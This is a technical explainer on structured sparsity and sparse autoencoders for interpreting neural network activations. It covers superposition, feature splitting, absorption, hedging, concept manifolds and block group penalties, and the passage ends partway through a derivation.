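# Structured sparsity for extracting interpretable features from neural network activations

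## Sparse dictionaries and what structure adds to them

Structured sparsity is a family of methods for breaking a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Each layer of a network that handles text or images produces a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token (a word or a piece of one) or small image patch. In the small language models that interpretability researchers often study, this vector has 512 or 1,024 entries. A single entry seldom has one clear meaning, because it often responds to several unrelated kinds of input.

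Researchers therefore look for *features*: properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation $x$ as a weighted sum,

$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and the number $f_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present.

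A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold a great many that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was present. When all five were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They call it *superposition* when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

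The drawback is interference, since reading along one feature's direction also picks up features whose directions overlap with it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose only the first is present, with strength $t$. Reading along its direction gives $t$, and reading along each of the other two gives $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both false readings, so recovery is exact. But if all three features are present with equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input with no features. So the features can be recovered only when few of them are present at once.

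### The sparse autoencoder

If each activation is a sum of a few directions out of a large unknown set, one can try to learn the set from many activations. The learned set is a *dictionary* and each direction in it an *atom*. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that rebuilds an activation from a few active atoms. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder computes coefficients and a decoder adds up the atoms:

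$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, with $d$ entries, and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. The *code* $z$ has $n$ entries, called *latents*, and $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is $n \times d$. The columns of the $d \times n$ decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the atoms. The vector $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is an offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ shifts the level at which each latent switches on.

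Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. Making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hold every atom at unit length in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

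The aim is to limit the number of nonzero coefficients, written $L_0$. L1 is an imperfect substitute because it penalises the size of each coefficient as well as whether it is nonzero. For a single unit-length atom whose correct coefficient is $a$, minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$. The fitted coefficient is therefore too small by a constant $\lambda/2$ whenever the atom is active, an error known as shrinkage.

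Gao and colleagues avoid it with TopK, an activation function that keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big)$$

The loss is now just the reconstruction error, and the researcher sets the number of active atoms directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$. In their experiments, TopK also reconstructed better than the ReLU version at equal sparsity, and the gap widened with scale. They trained one TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. A common variant, BatchTopK, fixes the average number of active atoms over a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more atoms than a simple one.

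### Which atoms may fire together

Neither sparsity rule takes any account of which atoms are active together. Consider a dictionary of three atoms. Atoms 1 and 2 are perpendicular and span a plane in which the activations for the twelve months lie on a ring, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues cite from experiments on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Atom 3 marks French text. Now compare three codes:

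- (0.8, 0.6, 0), a position on the ring of the months
- (0.8, 0, 0.6), one month coordinate plus French
- (0, 0.8, 0.6), the other month coordinate plus French

All three have an L1 norm of 1.4, so each incurs a penalty of $1.4\lambda$. TopK with $k = 2$ allows all three without any penalty. Renumbering the atoms would not change either result. The data do influence which atoms fire together, because the reconstruction term selects whichever atoms fit, and in text full of dates atoms 1 and 2 will often fire together. But the sparsity rule does not favor a dictionary in which they do. If anything, it favors a dictionary with a separate atom for each month, because representing a month would then take one active latent instead of two.

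Suppose instead that atoms 1 and 2 form a unit, atom 3 forms another, and the rule counts active units. The first code now has one active unit and the other two have two each, so the count depends on which atoms are active together.

The *support* of a code is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses "structured sparsity" in its classical sense, to mean sparsity with a prior over admissible supports. A prior here is a preference that the researcher fixes before seeing the data, and it may forbid some supports or only penalize them more. A *flat* dictionary, such as a standard SAE's, has a sparsity rule that treats every atom separately. A flat dictionary of twelve atoms with four active allows 495 supports. If the atoms are grouped into six pairs and two pairs are active, only 15 supports are possible.

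The simplest structure is the *block*, a set of atoms that switch on or off together and span a subspace. Few blocks are active on any input, but the coefficients inside an active block vary freely. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes the result as sparse across concepts and dense within each one, so a whole colour circle, for instance, can switch on as one unit. The coefficients must be allowed to be negative, because with a ReLU two perpendicular atoms could reach only a quarter of the ring of the months. Fel and colleagues therefore leave the ReLU out of their block methods.

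Trees suit nested concepts. Under a tree rule, an atom can be active only if its parent is, so "dog" cannot appear without "animal". The Matryoshka SAE is less strict. Its first few atoms must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger set that includes them must do the same, and so on. This orders the atoms through the reconstruction loss without restricting which ones can be active together. Shi and colleagues report that, on the language model Gemma-2-2B, this reduced one measure of feature absorption (defined below) from 0.49 to 0.05 at equal sparsity, while explained variance fell by two percentage points.

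Groups of atoms can also overlap. In a topographic dictionary, the atoms are arranged on a grid and each belongs to several neighbourhoods, which encourages nearby atoms to activate together.

Blocks, trees and grids restrict the code of a single activation, but a rule can also link the codes of neighbouring inputs. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) groups all the patches in one region of an image and penalises the number and strength of the latents the group uses overall, so its patches tend to use the same small set. A second penalty makes different regions compete for latents. This scheme imposes no arrangement on the atoms.

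### Failures and measures

The argument for adding structure is that flat dictionaries have faults. One is *feature splitting*, in which a single feature is spread over many atoms that each cover part of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of "math" splitting into "algebra" and "geometry" as the dictionary grows. They consider some splitting harmless, as in one of their dictionaries that has separate, easily identified latents for words that begin with a capital L and a small l.

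*Feature absorption*, in which a general latent does not fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent covers them, is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", because a latent for that word also carries the "starts with S" direction. The sparsity objective favors absorption because using one latent instead of two makes the representation sparser without making the reconstruction worse.

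*Averaging blur* is the opposite error, in which an atom settles at the weighted average of several distinct patterns and matches none of them sharply. The most similar error in the literature is "hedging", in which a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features. *Cross-seed consistency* is the extent to which dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting values contain the same features. Researchers usually check it by pairing atoms across runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

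Two scores recur in experiments on language models. The *CE score* is the share of a model's next-token performance that survives when reconstructions replace its activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, call it "loss recovered" and compute it as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary cross-entropy loss (its average error in predicting the next token), $H^*$ the loss with reconstructions in place, and $H_0$ the loss with the activations set to zero. A score of 1 means no damage. High values deserve some suspicion, because zeroing the activations ruins the model so thoroughly that even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent autoencoder scores 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicts text only as well as a model trained with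 a tenth of the compute.

The *AutoInterp score* measures how well a language model predicts a unit's activity from a written explanation of that unit. In SAEBench, a judge model reads examples that activate a latent and writes a description. It then uses the description to guess which sequences in a fresh set, some activating and some random, will activate the latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes the score as the fraction of correct guesses,

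$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

where $M$ is the number of test sequences, $y_m$ is 1 if the latent fires on sequence $m$ and 0 if it does not, $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's guess, and the bracket counts 1 when the two agree. Cunningham and colleagues used an older version, the correlation between predicted and actual strengths of activation, so AutoInterp figures from different papers are not always comparable.

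Another measure, *description length*, comes from information theory. It is the number of bits needed to transmit activations through a dictionary at a fixed error, including the bits for the list of active units, their coefficients, the leftover error and a share of the dictionary.

### From sparse coding to language models

Structured dictionaries are older than SAEs. Fel and colleagues trace them back to Olshausen and Field's 1996 sparse coding algorithm, which was trained only on natural images and learned small oriented edge detectors like those in the primary visual cortex. In 2000 Hyvärinen and Hoyer published independent subspace analysis, in which a feature is a subspace instead of a single direction. It reproduced the behaviour of cortical cells that respond to an edge regardless of its exact phase. Yuan and Lin's group lasso of 2006 introduced a penalty that keeps or discards whole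 groups of coefficients, and Jenatton and colleagues extended such penalties to trees and overlapping groups from 2010. When interpretability researchers began applying dictionary learning to language models in 2023, they used dictionaries without this structure. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small Pythia models and found their latents easier to explain automatically than individual neurons, random directions or the components from two classical decompositions, although in the residual stream (the running vector that passes from layer to layer) the advantage had nearly vanished by the final layer. Work on block-structured dictionaries for language and vision models followed only in the last few years.

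It is still unclear whether structured dictionaries find more consistent and more interpretable features than flat ones, and what they make worse in exchange. Good reconstruction can't settle this, because a dictionary can rebuild its inputs almost exactly from atoms that don't closely match the true features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 flat SAEs on synthetic activations generated from 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the full set of features, and the typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest atom. These were basic ReLU autoencoders with the L1 penalty, trained on data with an average of four to eight features active at a time, depending on the setting, so the result may not carry over to TopK SAEs or to sparser data.

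A structured rule might help training find the right parts, or it might impose an arrangement that the network does not have. Simply comparing the number of active blocks with the number of active atoms favors blocks, because a three-dimensional block carries three numbers and an atom carries one. As expected, Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction kept improving as they enlarged the blocks. Counting active atoms in both cases favors the flat dictionary, because it can use any combination of atoms.

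## Why single directions split features or average them

A feature that varies around a circle, such as the month of the year, is enough to produce both feature splitting and blurring by averaging in a flat dictionary. Which of the two appears depends mostly on how many atoms the dictionary uses for that feature. A small calculation illustrates this geometry, but it does not measure any real network.

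### A feature on a circle

Suppose the activations for one feature are $x(\theta) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with every angle equally likely. The dictionary has $N$ unit-length atoms for this feature, with nonnegative coefficients and only one atom active at a time. If an atom lies at an angle $\varphi$ from an activation, the best coefficient is $\cos\varphi$, and the error has squared length $\sin^2\varphi$. Because the activation has length 1, this is also the fraction of its energy (squared length) that the reconstruction loses.

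Each activation goes to the nearest atom, so each atom serves an arc of the circle. Let the arc run from $-a$ to $a$ and place the atom at an angle $\psi$ from its middle. The mean energy that the atom captures is

$$\frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a}\cos^2(\varphi-\psi)\,d\varphi = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos 2\psi\,\frac{\sin 2a}{2a}\right)$$

This is largest at $\psi = 0$, so minimising reconstruction error puts each atom at the middle of its arc. With three or more atoms, equal arcs are best, which gives $a = \pi/N$ and a mean energy loss of

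$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\sin 2a}{2a}\right), \qquad a = \frac{\pi}{N}$$

| Dictionary for the circle | Arc per atom | Mean energy lost | Energy lost at the edge of an arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 atoms | 90° | 18% | 50% |
| 8 atoms | 45° | 5% | 15% |
| 16 atoms | 22.5° | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| One two-dimensional block | whole circle | 0 | 0 |

With four atoms, each one is an average over a quarter of the ring. On a ring of months, each atom covers three months and matches at most one of them well, which is called averaging blur. With sixteen atoms the reconstruction is good, but the feature is split, since each atom fires on only a sixteenth of the ring and none represents the whole feature. For large $N$ the loss is close to $\pi^2/(3N^2)$, so doubling the number of atoms cuts it by a factor of four, and reaching a loss of 0.1% takes nearly 60 atoms. A two-dimensional block avoids the trade-off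 because two perpendicular atoms with signed coefficients reconstruct every point exactly.

This result depends largely on the rule that only one atom may be active. If two may be active, three atoms 120 degrees apart can reconstruct the whole circle exactly with non-negative coefficients, because every point lies between two of them. A flat dictionary can therefore represent a circle compactly if its sparsity budget allows two active atoms, though training may not find that solution. The calculation also assumes that the feature takes every value on the circle. If the activations for the months fell on exactly twelve points, twelve atoms would reconstruct them perfectly, and splitting would add no reconstruction error.

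Rotating all $N$ atoms by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, which is one reason to expect different training runs to find different atoms.

### Rare patterns lose the most

Blur does not fall evenly on everything an atom covers. Take two patterns, each of length 1 and 60 degrees apart, that never occur together, and let one atom serve both. If the first makes up a share $w$ of the cases, the atom with the least squared error lies at an angle $\alpha$ from it, where

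$$\tan 2\alpha = \frac{(1-w)\sin 120^\circ}{w + (1-w)\cos 120^\circ}$$

When the patterns are equally common, the atom lies midway between them, 30 degrees from each, and loses 25% of each pattern's energy. When the first pattern accounts for 90% of cases, the atom is only about 3 degrees from it, so it loses about 0.3% of the common pattern's energy and about 70% of the rare one's.

The average loss in the uneven case is 7.3%, much lower than the 25% in the even case, so the usual reconstruction measures would look good even though most of the rare pattern is missing. The small tilt does little to recover the rare pattern, since an atom pointing exactly at the common one would lose 75% of the rare pattern and 7.5% on average. The tilt mainly makes the atom a slightly impure detector of the common pattern.

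### Feature hedging

The patterns in that example never occur together, but features that do can merge in a similar way when there are too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this error, called hedging, in toy models and language models.

Their simplest experiments use an SAE with a single latent. Two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space, and each has strength 1 whenever present. When the two occur independently, the latent learns $f_1$ alone. The decoder's constant offset includes $f_2$ with a magnitude of 0.2, the probability that $f_2$ is present.

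The result changes when $f_2$ can occur only alongside $f_1$, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". In this experiment $f_2$ was present in 20% of the cases of $f_1$. The latent became a mixture, and its cosine similarity with $f_2$ was about a quarter of its similarity with $f_1$, in both the encoder and the decoder. The geometry of the two patterns predicts nearly the same number. Here the patterns are $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, which lie 45 degrees apart, and the second has twice the energy of the first. If they occur with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the best single direction lies at an angle $\alpha$ from $f_1$ with $\tan 2\alpha = 2q/p$. With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.05$, the angle is about 13 degrees and the ratio of the two similarities is 0.24. (This illustration ignores the offsets.)

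A stronger L1 penalty did not prevent the mixing. Since $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$, adding some of $f_2$ to the latent doesn't make it fire more often, so mixing adds little to the penalty. Chanin and colleagues then loosened the hierarchy, so that $f_2$ was present in 20% of the cases with $f_1$ and 10% of the cases without it. Hedging appeared with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and disappeared at 0.1. When they swapped these probabilities, the features were anti-correlated and the latent included a negative amount of $f_2$, which no increase in the penalty removed. In both the correlated and anti-correlated cases, an SAE with two latents learned the true features.

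Directly computing the loss for every mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ in the hierarchical case showed that the minimum lies between $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, even with no sparsity penalty. The squared error therefore produces hedging on its own, because reconstructing two features imperfectly gives a lower error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other. Feature absorption, by contrast, comes from the sparsity objective and gets worse as a dictionary gets wider. Hedging gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower, so choosing a smaller one to avoid absorption increases hedging.

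No one knows the true features of a language model, so measuring hedging there takes an indirect method. Chanin and colleagues train an SAE with $L$ latents, add 64 new ones and continue training. They also continue training a copy without the additions, as a control. If an old atom had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old atom should lose that part. Their *hedging degree* is

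$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\mathrm{new}}\,\delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\mathrm{rand}}\,\delta_i\rVert\Big)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between atom $i$ in the extended SAE and the same atom in the control, $P_{\mathrm{new}}$ projects onto the span of the new atoms, and $P_{\mathrm{rand}}$ projects onto the span of 64 random directions. The second term removes the overlap that chance alone would produce.

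They measured the hedging degree of SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. It was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below, and still above zero at the largest width. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs. In one case study, they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent learned to fire on style sheets linked in web pages. Of the old atoms, the one that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction belonged to a latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. Based on the toy experiments, hedging would be expected for this kind of pair, where one feature is general and the other specific.

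Hedging degree may also capture more than the mixing of separate features. If an SAE covers a circle with eight atoms and gains a ninth, the neighbouring atoms move to the middles of their new, smaller arcs, and part of that movement lies along the new atom. A positive hedging degree could therefore mean that the old atoms averaged several correlated features, or that they averaged regions of one multi-dimensional feature that the larger SAE divides more finely.

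The Matryoshka SAE's low absorption also comes with more hedging, because its first few atoms amount to a very narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues gave the smaller prefixes less weight in the loss. In a toy hierarchy with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level made hedging and absorption nearly cancel. On Gemma-2-2b, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inward gave better results than both the standard SAE and the ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several SAEBench measures, averaged over ten training runs. Higher weights did better on one test, the removal of spurious concepts, and the researchers could not explain why. They do not expect a single set of weights to cancel both errors for every feature.

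### How many atoms a feature can require

A circle spans only two dimensions. For features that span more, the number of atoms can grow much faster. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound for a feature whose activations lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace. They consider the activations of a fixed length $t$ and allow at most $k$ atoms to be active for the feature. Let $L^{(k)}(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of atoms such that every one of these activations lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the span of some $k$ of them. Then for $k < d$ and small enough $\varepsilon$,

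$$L^{(k)}(\varepsilon) \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. If $k \ge d$, then $d$ atoms suffice with no error at all.

The proof compares areas on a sphere. Any $k$ atoms span a subspace, and the activations within $\varepsilon$ of it form a band whose area is at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. A dictionary of $N$ atoms has at most $kN^k$ sets of up to $k$ atoms, so there are at most $kN^k$ bands. The bands must cover the feature's activations, so $N^k$ has to grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$. Taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

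For the circle, $d = 2$ and $k = 1$, so the exponent is 1. This agrees with the direct calculation, where the largest error is $t\sin(\pi/N)$ and so $N$ is close to $\pi t/\varepsilon$. The theorem allows signed coefficients, which would halve that count. For a six-dimensional feature with one active atom, the exponent is 5, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 32. With two active atoms the factor is 4, and with three it is 2. With six active atoms, a basis is enough to represent the feature.

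Several conditions limit how much this explains about real SAEs. The theorem assumes that the activations fill a patch of the sphere in all $d$ dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions does not, and about $t/\varepsilon$ atoms, up to a constant, are enough to approximate each point on it with a single atom, however many dimensions the curve passes through. The months are at best such a curve. Noise and interference from other features weaken the bound further. Dalili and Mahdavi extend it to activations that contain up to $s$ features at once, but $\varepsilon$ then becomes $\varepsilon + \eta + \mu s t$, where $\eta$ bounds the noise and $\mu$ measures how much the features' subspaces overlap. The last two terms don't shrink with $\varepsilon$, so demanding a smaller $\varepsilon$ eventually stops raising the number of atoms the bound requires.

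The condition $k < d$ matters most. SAEs on language models often have 60 or more active latents per token, far more than the dimension of a typical feature. Splitting is unavoidable only if so many features share those latents that each has fewer latents than dimensions.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on synthetic activations in 768 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of four features from a set of 256, and each feature had a known subspace of 1 to 16 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms and counted how many atoms supplied 90% of the dictionary's energy within each feature's subspace.

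| Active atoms per input | 1-dim. feature | 4-dim. | 8-dim. | 12-dim. | 16-dim. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

Most of these counts are about twice the feature's dimension, as expected if atoms come in opposite pairs to compensate for non-negative coefficients. The count is far higher only for 16-dimensional features at the smaller budget, where the SAE also reconstructs badly, capturing 47% of the variance in the feature's subspace instead of 93%. A tight budget can therefore cause severe splitting, and the effect sets in abruptly, but the TopK SAEs did not split the four-dimensional features much at either budget.

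Evidence for the bound in a real model is weaker. Dalili and Mahdavi took 726 reconstructions of time-related activations in GPT-2, which occupy about ten dimensions, and approximated each with a single scaled atom chosen from $N$ time-related atoms. The largest error fell slowly as $N$ grew, and they compared this decline with the theorem's slope. But in ten dimensions that slope is so shallow that halving the error takes at least 512 times as many atoms. The atoms also came from an SAE that wasn't trained to approximate each of these activations with a single atom, so a slow decline is only weak evidence for the bound.

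### What the L1 penalty rewards

Splitting also occurs when the budget does not force it. In another synthetic test, Dalili and Mahdavi trained dictionaries of 256 atoms on a circle, a sphere and a helix. The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs could use four atoms per input, twice the number of dimensions the circle spans, yet their latents still responded to short stretches of it. The covering bound does not apply to this case.

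Their second theorem offers an explanation for SAEs with an L1 penalty. It asks whether the objective can favor extra atoms even when the dictionary already contains a perfect basis for the feature. For a set of atoms $D$, they define the risk

$$R(D) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\min_{a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - Da\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1\right]$$

which uses the best possible code $a$ for each activation $h$ and averages over activations spread evenly on a sphere of radius $t$ in the feature's subspace. Start with $d$ perpendicular atoms that span this subspace. The penalty shrinks each coefficient by $\lambda$ (the factor of one half in the error term makes it $\lambda$ here instead of $\lambda/2$), so whenever all the coefficients are nonzero, the reconstruction leaves an error of $\lambda$ along every basis direction.

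An additional atom lowers the loss if its inner product with this leftover error exceeds $\lambda$. Let the new atom have unit length and coordinates $c$ in the basis. On activations whose signs match those of $c$, the inner product is $\lambda\lVert c\rVert_1$, and $\lVert c\rVert_1$ is greater than 1 for every unit direction except the basis directions and their opposites. So every new direction within the subspace helps on some activations, and elsewhere its coefficient can simply be zero. For $0 < \lambda < t/\sqrt{d}$, the risk falls by at least

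$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\big(\lVert c\rVert_1 - 1\big)^2\,\Pr(U_c)$$

where $U_c$ is the set of activations with matching signs and every basis coefficient nonzero. The new atom gives the dictionary no reach that it lacked before. It only makes certain activations cheaper to write down.

For an activation at 45 degrees on the circle, with $t = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, two perpendicular atoms need coefficients of about 0.61 each and give a loss of 0.131. A dedicated atom at 45 degrees needs one coefficient of 0.9 and gives a loss of 0.095. Ignoring shrinkage, the coefficients of two perpendicular atoms have an average L1 norm of $4/\pi$, or about 1.27, over the circle, while a single atom aligned with the activation needs a coefficient of 1. Splitting the circle into ever finer slices can therefore reduce the L1 penalty by up to about a fifth.

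Dalili and Mahdavi also prove a version for a dictionary of fixed width. If the spare atoms are copies of the basis atoms, rotating one copy slightly toward the diagonal lowers the risk, so this dictionary is not even a local minimum.

The theorem assumes optimal codes, but a real SAE computes its code with a single encoder layer, which may miss the best one. $R(D)$ is a lower bound on the loss of any SAE with those atoms, so a drop in $R(D)$ does not guarantee a drop in the trained network's loss. The theorem also covers only one feature. In a full dictionary, an atom used to split the circle is unavailable for other features, and the theorem does not account for this tradeoff.

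It also doesn't prove anything about TopK, which has no L1 penalty and no shrinkage. Dalili and Mahdavi say their results do not show that TopK training must end in a fragmented dictionary. There is an informal argument that it might, because using a single atom per value frees a slot in the budget for another feature. TopK fragmented the circle in their synthetic experiment, but in the test with 256 features it mostly used about two atoms per dimension. The difference may come from spare capacity, since the larger test had an average of only 16 atoms per feature.

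### What trained dictionaries do with curved features

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined trained dictionaries in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* A *concept manifold* is the curved, low-dimensional set of activations along which one concept varies. The researchers found manifolds for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. These manifolds affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers moved an activation along the path from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

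They say that an SAE *captures* a manifold if one small, fixed set of atoms reconstructs every point on it. The set can have no more atoms than the dimension of the space the manifold occupies. The alternative is *tiling*, in which different atoms cover different regions, and it takes two forms. In *shattering*, the sets of atoms active in different regions hardly overlap, as with the single-atom codes on the circle. In *dilution*, the sets overlap a lot, but no small group of atoms reconstructs the whole manifold.

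They prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures the manifold to within a small error if the dictionary contains $k$ atoms that span the manifold's $k$-dimensional space and the absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms is below $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle, $k = 2$ and the limit is one third, so any two atoms must be at least about 70 degrees apart. A ring of eight atoms, whose neighbours are 45 degrees apart, violates this condition. The theorem therefore assumes there are no redundant slices, whereas Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem concerns whether an L1 objective would create them. Both can be true, because a compact solution may exist even if training rewards moving away from it.

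Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on synthetic sums of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. With very few active atoms per input, the SAEs shattered the shapes. With about four, compact groups of atoms spanned them, and with more, the SAEs diluted them. So TopK can capture manifolds, but only in a narrow range of sparsity. That range is hard to target in a language model, where the number and dimensions of the features are unknown. In a similar synthetic test, Fel and colleagues found that a TopK SAE recovered only about 53% of the variance of each known factor, compared with 93% or more for block methods.

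Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 to 256 active latents, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added atoms one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Reconstruction kept improving until the number of atoms was well above the dimension of the manifold's space, then levelled off. They conclude that all these SAEs are in the dilution regime.

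The individual latents look like detectors for parts of a scale. On the days of the week, the most active latent changes from one day to the next. Years are more complicated because many latents fire on years that end in the same digit, while others encode the decade. It is debatable whether this counts as fragmentation, because the last digit and the decade are both sensible features of a year, and an SAE that separates them may have found something the model uses.

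Dalili and Mahdavi report comparable fragmentation for the months. In a published SAE on Mistral 7B, they selected 77 latents that each fired on at least a fifth of the occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens. The twelve latents that contributed most around the ring of the months carried only 28% of the activity of those 77. Dalili and Mahdavi also grouped similar atoms in published SAEs and divided the number of atoms in each group by the number of dimensions that held 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. Atoms in unrelated directions would give about 1.25 at that threshold, so this measure indicates moderate redundancy.

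### Regrouping the pieces after training

If an SAE has split a manifold across many atoms, it may be possible to group them afterwards. Grouping by cosine similarity fails when the manifold is a circle, because atoms on opposite sides point in opposite directions and atoms a quarter-turn apart are perpendicular, even though they all belong to one feature.

Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of firing instead. They set $s_i = 1$ if atom $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnetic spins:

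$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each atom fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two atoms tend to fire together, or not to, after accounting for all the other atoms. Couplings are positive when a fixed group captures a manifold, and strongly negative when the manifold is shattered, because only one atom fires at a time. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings. The method therefore looks for groups with strong couplings of either sign.

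In the synthetic data, the couplings formed groups that matched the true manifolds, and decoding through each group recovered the manifold's shape. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature). The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is, separated the three most clearly. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths did not. The comparison is small, with only the top three latents used for each manifold.

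Applied to a whole BatchTopK SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a previously undescribed manifold for the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text.

Regrouping can't always distinguish the parts of one concept from two related concepts, because separate features that often occur together also have a positive coupling. Latents that respond to several things at once make the distinction even harder. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach unreliable and describe it as a workaround until there are dictionaries that treat a whole geometric object as their basic unit.

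## How a group penalty selects blocks

Suppose a block dictionary has $G$ blocks of $b$ atoms each. The columns of the $d \times b$ matrix $D_g$ are the atoms of block $g$, and the vector $z_g$ holds their coefficients. Leaving out the offset, the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = \sum_g D_g z_g$. The L1 norm and $L_0$ both have block versions:

$$\lVert z \rVert_{2,1} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \lVert z_g \rVert_2, \qquad \lVert z \rVert_{2,0} = \#\{g : z_g \neq 0\}$$

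One group penalty is the *$L_{2,1}$ norm*, the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the blocks' coefficient vectors. Another is the number of active blocks. If every block has only one atom, these reduce to the $L_1$ norm and $L_0$, respectively.

Two atoms with coefficients 3 and 4 have an L2,1 norm of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ if they share a block and $3 + 4 = 7$ if each has its own. The penalty therefore favors putting atoms that fire together in the same block. This grouping suits the two axes of a ring, but grouping two distinct concepts that often occur together lowers the penalty in the same way, so one block may end up holding both.

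### Thresholds for whole blocks

Let $v$ be the coefficients of one block before any sparsity rule applies. The penalised coefficients $u$ minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - u \rVert_2^2 + \theta \lVert u \rVert_2$$

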